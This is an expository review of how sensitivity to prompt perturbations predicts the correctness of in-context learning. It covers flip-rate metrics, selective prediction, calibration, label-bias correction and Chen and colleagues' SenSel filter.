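# Sensitivity to perturbation as a predictor of correctness in in-context learning

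## What sensitivity is and how a system can abstain on it

In-context learning gets a language model to perform a task by putting instructions and a few worked examples in its prompt, without changing the model's weights. For example, to sort product reviews into positive and negative, a user writes an instruction, adds a few labelled reviews and the new review, and takes the model's next output as the label. The method needs very little labelled data, but the answer often depends on details of the prompt that should not matter. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) lists several, including the choice and order of the examples, the definition of the labels and the phrasing of the prompt.

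A perturbation is a small change to the input, such as a reworded instruction. The sensitivity of a prediction is how much it changes when the input is perturbed. Most research treats sensitivity as a defect to be removed with better prompts or training, but a smaller body of work uses it to judge which answers are likely to be right. If answers that stay the same when the input is reworded are right more often than answers that change, a system can show users the stable answers and withhold the rest.

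Larger and newer models are still sensitive to the prompt. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, cites measurements by Cao and colleagues on the Llama-2-chat models. The 70-billion-parameter version performed better on average than the 7-billion-parameter version, but its standard deviation across prompts was also slightly higher, at 0.156 compared with 0.133. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), later models may not need carefully crafted examples but are still affected by phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools.

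In Sadrieh's own experiments on four models from two families, an average of 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example. A phrasing that helps with one review hurts with another, and a single phrasing is rarely the best or the worst for all of them. Finding a better prompt therefore solves only part of the problem, which is a good reason to check predictions one at a time.

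### Three parts of a prompt that can change

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, describe the prompt as an instruction, a few labelled examples in some order, and a test input. The model assigns a probability to each label as the next word, and the most probable label is the prediction. They used four examples because performance levelled off after that. The table shows such a prompt. The two instructions come from their study, and the reviews are invented.

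| Part of the prompt | Original | After a perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Is this product review positive? | Based on this review, would the user recommend this product? |
| Four labelled examples | (1) "Lasts two days on one charge." Positive. (2) "Broke within a week." Negative. (3) "Exactly what I needed." Positive. (4) "The strap is too short to use." Negative. | The same four in the order 3, 1, 4, 2 |
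| Test input | "Quieter than my old kettle, but it takes an age to boil." | "It makes less noise than my last kettle but boils very slowly." |

Chen and colleagues perturbed the first two parts. For the instruction, they took about seven human-written alternatives per task from PromptSource, a public collection. They also produced variants automatically, ten by deleting a random fifth of the instruction's tokens (words or pieces of words) and ten with a paraphrasing model. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, kept the instruction fixed and perturbed the test input, generating versions that differ from the original in some positions.

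Some of these perturbations can change the right answer. Reordering the examples cannot, but rewording the instruction sometimes can. A buyer may like a kettle and still not recommend it, so the two instructions in the table are not quite equivalent. Editing the test input carries the most risk, since one new word can reverse the sentiment of a review. If the model then correctly changes its label, the change still counts towards its sensitivity.

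### Two ways to count the changes

The simplest measure, and the one that Chen and colleagues use, is the flip rate. This is the share of perturbed prompts whose answer differs from the answer to the original prompt. With $\hat{y}_0$ for the original answer and $\hat{y}_1, \ldots, \hat{y}_n$ for the answers to $n$ perturbed prompts,

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \neq \hat{y}_0],$$

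where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. Lu and colleagues use the variation ratio, which they take from a 1965 work by Freeman. It pools all $n+1$ answers, the original's included, and measures how many fall outside the most common one:

$$\text{variation ratio} = 1 - \frac{f_m}{n+1},$$

where $f_m$ is the number of times the most common answer occurs.

Suppose a task has three possible answers, A, B and C. The original prompt yields A, and five reworded prompts yield A, A, B, A and C. Two of those five answers differ from the original, so the flip rate is 2/5, or 0.40. A is the answer to four of all six prompts, so the variation ratio is 1 − 4/6, or 0.33. The prediction is moderately unstable by both measures.

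Now suppose that the original prompt yields B and all five reworded prompts yield A. The flip rate is 1.00, the highest possible value, but the variation ratio is only 1 − 5/6, or 0.17. The measures diverge because the flip rate compares the other answers with the original one, while the variation ratio measures disagreement among all six answers, five of which are A. A filter based on the flip rate would discard this prediction, but the same six answers give at least as much reason to replace B with A. Combining answers across phrasings is an established alternative to discarding predictions, and Sadrieh describes a family of methods that do this. It needs the same extra calls to the model as the filter does, and it leaves no question unanswered.

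### Rewording the prompt and repeating it

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, because it usually draws each next word at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. Repeating the prompt and comparing the answers is another way to look for instability. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) calls this "direct sampling" and uses "perturbation-based sampling" for comparing answers to altered inputs.

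Repeating a prompt and rewording it can lead to opposite conclusions about a model's stability. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a fixed table of gene statistics and asked for a ranked list of twenty genes, running each prompt ten times. Repeated runs of the same prompt produced highly stable lists. Riasat then compared two wordings of the request using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of genes that two lists share by the number that appear in either. The index was 1.00 for Claude, 0.74 for GPT-5.2 and 0.08 for Gemini, whose lists shared only about three genes. Repeating the prompt alone would have made Gemini's list look settled. However, one wording stressed statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, so part of the shift may be a reasonable response to a different request.

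### Answering only below a cut-off

Selective prediction means answering only when a confidence score passes a cut-off and abstaining otherwise. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the idea to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition. They define a selective classifier as having two components, one that predicts a label and one that assigns a confidence score. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) states the abstention rule for an uncertainty score instead, so the system answers if the score is at or below the cut-off. The flip rate is an uncertainty score, and Chen and colleagues negate it to get a confidence score without changing the decisions.

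Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. Selective accuracy is the accuracy on those inputs alone, and it is the accuracy that users see:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{answered}}{\text{all inputs}}, \qquad \text{selective accuracy} = \frac{\text{answered and right}}{\text{answered}}.$$

Many papers instead report selective risk, which is one minus selective accuracy when each answer is scored as right or wrong. Neither number means much alone, because a system can usually raise its selective accuracy by answering fewer questions, and it can avoid all mistakes by answering none.

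An invented example of ten predictions, each tested with five perturbed prompts, illustrates the trade-off between accuracy and coverage. The seven correct predictions have flip rates of 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the three wrong ones have flip rates of 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If the system never abstains, its accuracy is 70%.

| Highest flip rate that the system accepts | Answered | Right | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
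|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 40% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 5 | 60% | 83% |
| 0.4 | 7 | 6 | 70% | 86% |
| 0.6 | 9 | 7 | 90% | 78% |
| No filter | 10 | 7 | 100% | 70% |

With a cut-off of 0.2, the system answers six questions and gets five of them right, so accuracy rises from 70% to 83% at 60% coverage. It discards two wrong answers and two right ones, so users see five right answers instead of seven. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

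One wrong answer remains, with a flip rate of 0. It is a stable error, a wrong answer that the model keeps giving when it is asked again or asked differently. No cut-off on the flip rate can remove it without refusing every question. The strictest cut-off, 0, does worse than slightly looser ones. At that cut-off the system answers four questions, and selective accuracy falls back to 75% because one of the four answers is the stable error.

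If the task has only two labels, a majority vote over the six answers to each question is a serious alternative to abstaining. For the wrong prediction with a flip rate of 0.8, four of the five perturbed prompts give the other label, so the vote would switch the prediction to the correct one. The two predictions with a flip rate of 0.6 end in three-to-three ties, and the system can leave them unchanged. Voting gives 80% accuracy with every question answered, compared with 83% for abstaining, which leaves four in ten unanswered. Neither method catches the stable error.

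### Ranking and calibration

A cut-off can separate correct answers from wrong ones only as well as the confidence score ranks them. The usual measure of this ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as one half (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*). A score that ranks answers at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5.

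Seven right and three wrong predictions make 21 pairs. The wrong prediction with a flip rate of 0.8 ranks below all seven right ones, which adds 7 points. The wrong one at 0.6 ranks below six of them and ties with the seventh, which adds 6.5. The stable error ranks below none and ties with three, which adds 1.5. The total is 15 out of 21, which gives an AUROC of 0.71. The stable error accounts for 5.5 of the 6 points lost.

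The AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so researchers can use it to compare sources of confidence. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) used it to compare rewording a question with repeating it. With each method, they drew six answers per question from GPT-3.5 and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied in meaning. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, six answers to one phrasing gave an AUROC of 0.79, and one answer to each of six paraphrases gave 0.85. On a second set, Natural Questions, the figures were 0.67 and 0.70.

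The advantage is less clear across methods and newer models. Wang and Zhang tested four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on three sets of open-ended questions. Their two perturbation-based methods averaged 0.78 and 0.76, and nine direct-sampling methods fell between 0.76 and 0.78. Those methods also differ in how they compare answers. The experiment by Cox and colleagues changes only where the samples come from, so it isolates the effect of rewording better, but it covers only older models.

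Calibration is a separate property of a confidence score. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of success, so that about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, with each group weighted by its size.

To compute the ECE for the ten predictions, we define confidence as one minus the flip rate and group predictions that have the same confidence. The four predictions with a confidence of 1 have an accuracy of 0.75, so their gap is 0.25. The gaps for confidences of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 are 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, for groups of two, one, two and one. The weighted average is 0.22. Changing the five confidence values to 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.10 lowers the ECE to 0.12, so the new values are considerably better calibrated.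 But the order of the predictions stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.71 and the filter can still choose only among the rows of the table above.

Rabanser and Papernot prove that a recalibration that preserves the order of the scores leaves the accepted set at any given coverage unchanged. In their experiments on image classifiers, temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, consistently reduced the ECE but barely improved selective performance. Averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders the predictions, improved selective performance most. Their main experiments use images, but the proof does not depend on the kind of data.

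A filter therefore needs only good ranking if someone chooses its cut-off by trying values on labelled data. Calibration matters when the score has to work as a probability, for instance when a user reads it as one or a policy fixes the cut-off in advance. Terven and colleagues use a policy of this kind, where a right answer scores $1-\tau$, a wrong one scores $-\tau$ and an abstention scores 0. Answering then has a positive expected score whenever the probability of being right exceeds $\tau$. A system can follow this rule only if its confidence scores are calibrated.

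Their results also show how much a better score can add on top of calibration. They compared two filters on TriviaQA answers from Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. One filter used the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, and the other used a separately trained scorer. Both went through the same calibration step. The trained scorer raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of errors among the answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

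Rabanser and Papernot also give the highest selective accuracy that any score can reach at each coverage. A perfect score ranks every right answer ahead of every wrong one. If the model is right on a share $a$ of all inputs, selective accuracy under that ranking is 100% up to a coverage of $a$, and $a$ divided by coverage beyond that. For the ten predictions $a$ is 0.70, so a perfect score would reach 100% at 60% coverage, 17 points above the flip rate's accuracy. At 90% coverage the maximum is 78%, which the flip rate reaches.

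The filter falls short partly because the measure is coarse. Five perturbed prompts allow only six possible flip rates, so many predictions tie, and the filter cannot rank tied predictions. Four of the ten predictions share a flip rate of 0. More perturbations would split some of these ties, but each would require another call to the model. They would not distinguish a right answer from a stable error, or from an answer that holds only because of label bias, the tendency of a model to favour one label regardless of the input.

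## The first measurement of the link between sensitivity and accuracy

Researchers knew that in-context learning was sensitive to the prompt well before anyone measured how that sensitivity related to accuracy. Chen and colleagues did so in a study that they first posted in 2022 and published in its final version in the Findings of EMNLP in December 2023. They found that predictions which change under perturbation are wrong more often. They also found that label bias hides much of the sensitivity, so they corrected for it before looking at accuracy.

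### How the study worked

The experiments used two open models, GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, whose 6 billion and 2.7 billion parameters make them very small by current standards. The ten datasets are all classification tasks. Four have two labels. In three of these, the model decides whether Amazon, Yelp or film reviews are positive or negative, and in the fourth, WikiQA, it decides whether a sentence answers a question. The other six have more labels and cover news topics (AG News, four labels), encyclopedia categories (DBPedia, fourteen labels), question topics (Yahoo Answers), star ratings (Yelp reviews), and emotions expressed in short texts (two datasets).

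The choice of examples affects the results, so Chen and colleagues drew five random sets of four examples and repeated every measurement with each set. They treated three kinds of perturbation separately: human-written instructions, automatic variants of the instruction, and new orders of the same examples.

For every test input, they recorded whether the original answer was right and how often it flipped under each kind of perturbation. They computed the Pearson correlation between correctness and flip rate, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means predictions with high flip rates are right less often.

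### How label bias hides sensitivity

A model that labels every review "positive" never changes its answer, so its flip rate is 0 both on the positive reviews, which it gets right, and on the negative ones, which it gets wrong. Its flip rate therefore can't be used to predict which of its answers are correct. Few models are this extreme, but many lean towards one label.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, traced this bias in GPT-3 to three sources. The model favours labels that are frequent among the prompt's examples, appear near the end of the prompt, or have names that are common in its training text. When a prompt had three positive examples followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test inputs negative. On DBPedia, where every category is equally common, GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

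These biases usually add up to a simple shift in the model's probabilities. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave many negative inputs high probabilities of being positive, so the default rule of answering "positive" above 0.5 produced frequent errors. Raising the cut-off to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy on the validation set, which shows that the model could tell positive inputs from negative ones.

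A misplaced cut-off can hide a change in the model's judgement. In the invented example below, both instructions bias the model towards "positive", the first more strongly. A test input with no content shows how strong each bias is.

| | Original instruction | Reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Positive probability for an input with no content | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Positive probability for the review | 0.75 | 0.78 |
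| Label with a cut-off of 0.5 | Positive | Positive |
| Label after correcting for the push | Negative | Positive |

The uncorrected label stays the same under both instructions because both probabilities are far above 0.5. Compared with an empty input, however, the review looks slightly negative under the first instruction and slightly positive under the second, so correcting for the bias reveals a flip in the label.

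Bias can also produce flips. If one order of the examples pushes the model towards "positive" and another towards "negative", many answers change even if the model ranks the reviews the same way both times. Zhao and colleagues saw the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on SST-2, a sentiment dataset, range from 54.3% to 93.4% as they reordered the examples. Correcting the bias would remove such flips, so it isn't obvious whether a correction raises or lowers sensitivity overall.

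### Two ways to correct label bias

Zhao and colleagues proposed a method called contextual calibration, which estimates the bias from an input with no content. The system keeps the instruction and the examples, puts "N/A" where the test input would go, and records the probability of each label. An unbiased model would give two labels 50% each. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. The system then divides each label's probability for a real input, $\hat{p}_k$, by its probability for the empty one, $\hat{c}_k$, and picks the label with the largest quotient:

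$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \frac{\hat{p}_k}{\hat{c}_k}.$$

Suppose a review gets 58% for "positive" and 42% for "negative". Dividing these by the content-free probabilities gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, so the corrected label is "negative". With two labels, the method is equivalent to moving the cut-off for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.618. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three content-free inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a masking symbol. The bias depends on the examples, their order and the format, so each perturbed prompt needs its own correction.

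The method assumes that "N/A" is neutral, which is false for some tasks. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of QNLI, a dataset of question-sentence pairs. When "N/A" fills both slots, the two texts match, and the model favours the label meaning that the sentence answers the question. Dividing by that label's probability then adds a new bias. WikiQA also pairs questions with sentences, so it could have the same problem.

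Prototypical calibration needs no empty input. Han, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, instead look at how the model's outputs cluster on real, unlabelled inputs. The method has four steps:

1. Run the prompt on a small set of unlabelled inputs from the task, and record the log probability of every label for each input. With two labels, each input becomes a point with two coordinates.
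2. Fit a Gaussian mixture to these points, with one bell-shaped cluster per label. The fitting procedure depends on its starting values, so Han and colleagues run it 100 times.
3. Match clusters to labels one to one. The best matching has the highest sum of average log probabilities, where each cluster contributes its average for the label assigned to it. The same sum decides which of the 100 fits to keep.
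4. For a new input with log probabilities $x$, find the cluster under which $x$ is most likely, and answer with that cluster's label.

In symbols, the last step chooses

$$\hat{n} = \arg\max_n \; \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_n, \Sigma_n),$$

where $\mu_n$ and $\Sigma_n$ are the centre and spread of cluster $n$. A standard Gaussian mixture would also weight each cluster by its share of the unlabelled inputs. Han and colleagues drop those weights because the shares may differ in the test data. An unbalanced set of unlabelled inputs still lowers accuracy somewhat, but in their tests on two datasets the method beat contextual calibration even when the imbalance was extreme.

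With GPT-J and four examples per prompt, average accuracy on Chen and colleagues' nine datasets was 68.0% without correction, 72.9% with contextual calibration and 77.3% with prototypical calibration. They used prototypical calibration for their main results and report that the same observations hold with contextual calibration. Prototypical calibration requires a fixed list of labels, so it does not work for open-ended answers.

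### Sensitivity before and after the correction

Chen and colleagues found that correcting for label bias raised sensitivity for both models and all three kinds of perturbation, so overall the bias had hidden more flips than it produced. Adjusted sensitivity was 99% higher than the raw value on average, and up to 2.8 times as high. For GPT-J with human-written instructions, the average flip rate rose by about half, from 0.29 to 0.43, which was one of the smaller increases. The adjusted rate for GPT-Neo was 0.50.

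Some of the new flips could come from the correction itself. If the system fits new clusters for each perturbed prompt, chance differences between the fits will move the boundary, and inputs near it will change label. Han and colleagues' results suggest this effect is usually small. They ran GPT-J without examples in the prompt and changed only the unlabelled inputs used for fitting. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 percentage points on Amazon reviews, 0.4 on AG News and 1.5 on DBPedia, but it reached 6.1 on TREC, a question-classification dataset that Chen and colleagues did not use. Contextual calibration also gave higher sensitivity, even though it fits no clusters.

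Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have significantly underestimated how sensitive in-context learning is. That is true of the model's underlying judgement, but for someone who uses a model without correction, the raw flip rate still correctly measures how often the answer changes.

### How strong the correlation is

After the correction, flip rate and accuracy were negatively correlated on average for every combination of model and perturbation.

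| Perturbation | GPT-J-6B | GPT-Neo-2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written instructions | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| Automatic variants of the instruction | −0.38 | −0.28 |
| Reordered examples | −0.40 | −0.35 |

The paper describes the correlation as strongest for human-written instructions, at −0.39 on both models, but its results on GPT-J show a slightly stronger correlation for reordered examples, at −0.40. These averages have standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03 across the five example sets, so the difference is too small to matter. On GPT-Neo, the correlation is clearly stronger for human-written instructions than for automatic variants.

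Chen and colleagues call the correlation strong, but a correlation of −0.40 means that a straight-line relationship with the flip rate accounts for only 16% of the variance in correctness. The ten invented predictions used earlier to illustrate abstention have a similar correlation between flip rate and correctness, −0.43, even though one of them is a stable error.

The average correlations also hide large differences between datasets. On DBPedia, reordering the examples gave a correlation of −0.82 with GPT-J and −0.76 with GPT-Neo. On WikiQA, human-written instructions gave 0.04 with GPT-J, with a standard deviation of 0.10, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. A developer who tested only on DBPedia would greatly overestimate how well sensitivity predicts correctness on other datasets.

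The correlations for raw sensitivity, reported in an appendix to the study, are weaker. This fits the account of label bias above. An answer that stays the same only because of the bias has a raw flip rate near 0 whether it is right or wrong, and every such wrong answer weakens the correlation.

All of these figures compare individual predictions within a dataset. Lu and colleagues studied the separate question of whether prompts with higher average sensitivity also have lower average accuracy.

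### The typicality explanation

Chen and colleagues suggest an intuitive explanation for the link. They assume that a prompt works by calling up a concept the model already has, such as sentiment. If the answer for an input depends on exactly how the prompt calls up that concept, the input is probably an unusual case of it, and unusual cases are harder. For example, a positive review that praises a kettle's quietness but complains about its speed is less typical than one that praises everything. The model's answer to such a review would plausibly change with the prompt and often be wrong.

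The study doesn't test this explanation. It has no separate measure of how typical an input is, and the authors state that their result is correlational. They leave open why sensitivity and accuracy are related, including whether predictions are sensitive because the model is uncertain.

### Why two labels produce a link by arithmetic

Part of the answer needs no assumption about typicality. The derivation that follows is not from Chen and colleagues, and uses only elementary probability.

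If a task has two labels and a model gives different answers to two wordings of the same question, one answer must be right and the other wrong. Right and wrong answers are therefore involved in the same number of disagreements. If the model is usually right, it gives fewer wrong answers, so each wrong answer is involved in more disagreements on average than each right answer.

Let $p$ be the probability that a random wording gives the right answer for a particular input. It is near 1 for easy inputs and near 0 for inputs the model almost always gets wrong. Assume that the original wording comes from the same pool as the perturbed ones, and that the answers to different wordings are independent once the input is fixed. Let $C$ be 1 if the original answer is right and 0 if wrong, and let $F$ be the flip rate.

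The original answer is right with probability $p$, and each other wording then disagrees with it with probability $1-p$. The original answer is wrong with probability $1-p$, and each other wording then disagrees with probability $p$. For a fixed input this gives

$$E[FC] = p(1-p), \qquad E[F] = 2p(1-p).$$

Now average over all inputs. Let $m$ be the mean of $p(1-p)$, and let $A$ be accuracy, which is the mean of $p$. The covariance, which has the same sign as the correlation, is

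$$\mathrm{Cov}(F, C) = m - 2mA = (1-2A)\,m.$$

If some answers depend on the wording, $m$ is positive. The link is then negative exactly when accuracy exceeds one half. It disappears at one half and becomes positive below that, so stable answers are wrong more often than unstable ones.

Suppose 60% of inputs have $p = 1$, 30% have $p = 0.6$ and 10% have $p = 0.2$. Accuracy is 80% and $m$ is 0.088. The average flip rate is $m/A$ = 0.11 for right answers and $m/(1-A)$ = 0.44 for wrong ones. The correlation is −0.50 with seven perturbed prompts and approaches −0.55 with very many, because the flip rate is noisier when there are fewer perturbations.

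The size of the link depends on $m$ as well as on accuracy. If 80% of inputs have $p = 1$ and the other 20% have $p = 0$, accuracy is again 80%, but no answer ever flips, so every error is stable and the flip rate can't predict errors. The same is true of the model that always answers "positive", because $p$ is 1 for every positive review and 0 for every negative one. Correcting its bias can increase $m$, by letting the wording affect the answer, and raise accuracy above one half. Both changes make the covariance more negative, which is consistent with the weaker correlations for raw sensitivity.

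A further consequence fits poorly with the typicality explanation. If $p$ is 0.8 for every input, no input is harder than any other, yet right answers still flip 20% of the time and wrong answers 80%. The flip rate is informative because it indicates whether the original wording happened to give the less common answer. A majority vote over many wordings would correct nearly all of the errors.

A negative correlation between flip rate and accuracy is therefore not enough to show that sensitive inputs are harder. The variation ratio would be a better test, because it treats the original answer like all the others. With many wordings and the same $p$ everywhere, the ratio is about 0.2 for every input, so it cannot predict which original answers are right. If it predicted accuracy on real data, some inputs would have to be harder than others.

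### More than two labels

With three or more labels, two answers can differ and both be wrong. These disagreements fall only on wrong answers, which makes the link more negative. Let $D$ be the probability that two random wordings give different wrong answers to the same randomly chosen input. The covariance becomes

$$\mathrm{Cov}(F, C) = (1-2A)\,m - A\,D.$$

With more than two labels, the link can be negative even when accuracy is below one half. Suppose there are five labels, and for every input the model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and each wrong answer with probability 0.15. Right answers then flip 60% of the time and wrong ones 85% of the time.

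How much this helps depends on whether the model's errors are spread over several labels. If the model always confuses the right label with the same wrong one, as it might confuse four stars with five, $D$ is 0 and the threshold is again one half. The link between sensitivity and accuracy should therefore be strongest in tasks with many unrelated labels, provided that the wording affects the answers.

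### Checking the prediction against the datasets

The four datasets with two labels provide the most direct check. The table gives their correlations after the correction for label bias.

| Dataset | GPT-J, human | GPT-J, automatic | GPT-J, order | GPT-Neo, human | GPT-Neo, automatic | GPT-Neo, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | −0.55 | −0.39 | −0.46 | −0.57 | −0.22 | −0.48 |
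| Yelp reviews | −0.61 | −0.41 | −0.52 | −0.54 | −0.19 | −0.46 |
| Film reviews | −0.49 | −0.39 | −0.47 | −0.48 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| WikiQA | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.36 | −0.10 | −0.33 |

Sentiment classification is easy for these models. Han and colleagues report 95.8% accuracy for GPT-J on Amazon reviews with four examples and prototypical calibration. At that accuracy, the formula predicts a negative correlation, and all six values for the dataset are negative. The results for Yelp and film reviews follow the same pattern.

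WikiQA matters most here because a correlation near zero should go with an accuracy near one half. Chen and colleagues report F1, a score that combines precision and recall, instead of accuracy. For a baseline filter on GPT-J, F1 averaged over different levels of coverage was about 40 out of 100 on WikiQA and 94 on Amazon reviews. On GPT-Neo, F1 on WikiQA was higher, at about 46, and two of the three correlations for that model and dataset are clearly negative. These results agree with the prediction but don't confirm it, since F1 can be low while accuracy is high if one label is rare. A proper test would check whether the sign of the correlation reverses on two-label tasks where accuracy is known to be below one half.

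The datasets with more labels also fit reasonably well. DBPedia has fourteen labels, so errors can spread across many wrong answers, and Han and colleagues report an accuracy of 91.9% for GPT-J. DBPedia's correlations are the strongest in the study, from −0.53 to −0.82. AG News has four labels and an accuracy of 79.9%, and its correlation for reordered examples on GPT-J is −0.38.

The correlation is much weaker for star ratings of Yelp reviews, at −0.25 to −0.27 on GPT-J and −0.14 to −0.21 on GPT-Neo. Han and colleagues did not test that dataset, but on a similar five-way sentiment task GPT-J was right only 46.2% of the time. If accuracy on the Yelp ratings is also below one half, the negative correlations must come from errors that scatter across several wrong ratings. If the models tend to confuse neighbouring ratings, their errors would scatter less, which would keep the correlations small.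 The accuracies come from a different study with different prompts, so they are better evidence for the direction of these comparisons than for their exact size.

The formula assumes that a perturbed prompt is as good as the original on average, which is doubtful for the automatic variants. The assumption holds for a reordered prompt if the original order was random, but an instruction that has lost a fifth of its tokens is probably worse than the original. Damaged instructions turn right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse, which raises the flip rate of right answers and weakens the link. The correlations for automatic variants are indeed weaker than those for human instructions in all six comparisons on the three review datasets. Another possible reason is that many automatic variants change too little to flip any answers, which is plausible because human instructions caused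 the most flips of the three kinds of perturbation.

### Why the wording matters more for some inputs

The derivation takes $p$ as given and doesn't explain why some answers depend on the wording. Decision boundaries are one possible explanation. Han and colleagues found that the best boundary differs from prompt to prompt, and that a badly placed one can reduce accuracy from near the best published results to the level of random guessing. When a new wording shifts the model's probabilities, an input's label can change only if the input is close to the boundary. The model also separates these inputs least well, which would make them harder in the way the typicality explanation requires.

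Why the probabilities shift at all is the subject of *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. It compares prompts with the same meaning through their hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer. To a first approximation, the change in the log probability of the next token is at most the product of two quantities:

$$|\Delta \log \pi| \le \|\nabla_h \log \pi\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|.$$

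The first quantity measures how strongly the output responds to a change in the hidden state, and the second is the distance between the hidden states of the two prompts. An image classifier pulls inputs of the same class together in its middle layers, but language models pushed prompts with the same meaning apart. On a set of school science questions, the distance in Llama-3.2-3B grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70.

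A high upper bound permits a large change but doesn't prove that one occurs, so the researchers also forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer. This consistently reduced sensitivity, which is causal evidence about why models are sensitive that the correlation study lacks. However, the evidence covers only small models, with at most 4 billion parameters, and it doesn't explain why the answers that change are more often wrong.

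The same work found that in nine of eleven models, the prompt template explained more of the variation in the model's output scores than the question did. A template that raises the score of one label for every question produces label bias, which calibration can remove. When the template's effect varies between questions, it is harder to correct and can produce flips that remain after calibration.

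Vague prompts also cause flips, largely regardless of how hard the input is. According to *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026), many studies use minimal prompts that barely describe the task or don't list the allowed labels. The model then gives every label an extremely small probability and chooses between them almost at random. Prompts with full instructions gave higher accuracy and less variation. The models could often complete the task internally with either kind of prompt, and failed only when producing the answer.

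If vague prompts cause many of the flips, some sensitive predictions are wrong for a reason that a developer can fix. Withholding those predictions would improve accuracy on the rest, but listing the labels in the prompt might correct them without reducing coverage. Chen and colleagues used base models and read their answers from the probabilities of label words, a setup in which vague prompts can easily cause flips. Their correlations may therefore mix inputs that are hard for the model with inputs it could have handled with a clearer prompt.

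## Discarding sensitive predictions in the SenSel experiment

Chen and colleagues used the correlation to build a filter called SenSel, short for sensitivity-based selective prediction. SenSel computes its score using only the labels in the prompt. Other methods train a separate model to decide when to abstain, which takes far more labelled data than most users of in-context learning have.

SenSel beat a filter based on the model's own probabilities by one to five points on average. But the comparison favours SenSel, because SenSel calls the model many times per question and the other filter only once.

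### How the filter works

For each test input, the system takes four steps:

1. Run the original prompt, correct the result for label bias, and record the label.
2. Run the perturbed prompts on the same input, with the same kind of correction.
3. Compute the flip rate and put a minus sign in front of it. This is the confidence score.
4. Give the original label if the score reaches the cut-off, and abstain if it does not.

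Suppose the model labels a review "positive" under the original instruction and "negative" under two of seven alternative instructions. The score is −2/7, or about −0.29. With a cut-off of −0.2 the system abstains, and with a cut-off of −0.3 it answers "positive".

The number of model calls per question depends on the perturbation. Seven alternative instructions plus the original require eight calls, and the twenty automatic variants require 21. Four examples have 23 other orders, so reordering requires 24. Prototypical calibration adds calls before the system answers any questions, and Chen and colleagues ran it on 1,000 unlabelled inputs. If the system fits clusters separately for each prompt, calibrating eight prompts requires 8,000 calls.

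With seven alternative instructions, the score can take only eight values, from 0 to −1. On Amazon reviews, GPT-J's average flip rate after the correction was 0.10. At least 30% of the predictions must then have a flip rate of 0, since each of the others has a rate of 1/7 or more. The true share is probably much higher. A developer who wants to use this score to answer only the safest tenth of the questions would therefore have to choose at random among tied predictions.

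### The baselines and the metric

The main baseline, MaxProb, uses the probability of the predicted label as its confidence score. It needs one call per question and can reach almost any coverage, because probabilities rarely tie. The second baseline uses entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over all the labels:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

Low entropy means high confidence. MaxProb gives the same confidence to a prediction with label probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 as to one with 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but entropy ranks the first as more certain because one of its labels has zero probability.

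With two labels, the MaxProb and entropy baselines should rank predictions identically, because entropy falls whenever the higher probability rises. On Amazon reviews with contextual calibration, GPT-Neo's results are the same for both. With prototypical calibration the results differ, and on GPT-J MaxProb scores 94.2 and entropy 89.8. Either the two scores do not come from the same normalised probabilities, or rounding has created ties. In the setting that provides the main results, the baselines may therefore be weaker than they could be.

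Chen and colleagues write that MaxProb would be the best possible filter for a well-calibrated model. That is true only if the model's probability matches its chance of being right on each input, which a low expected calibration error does not guarantee.

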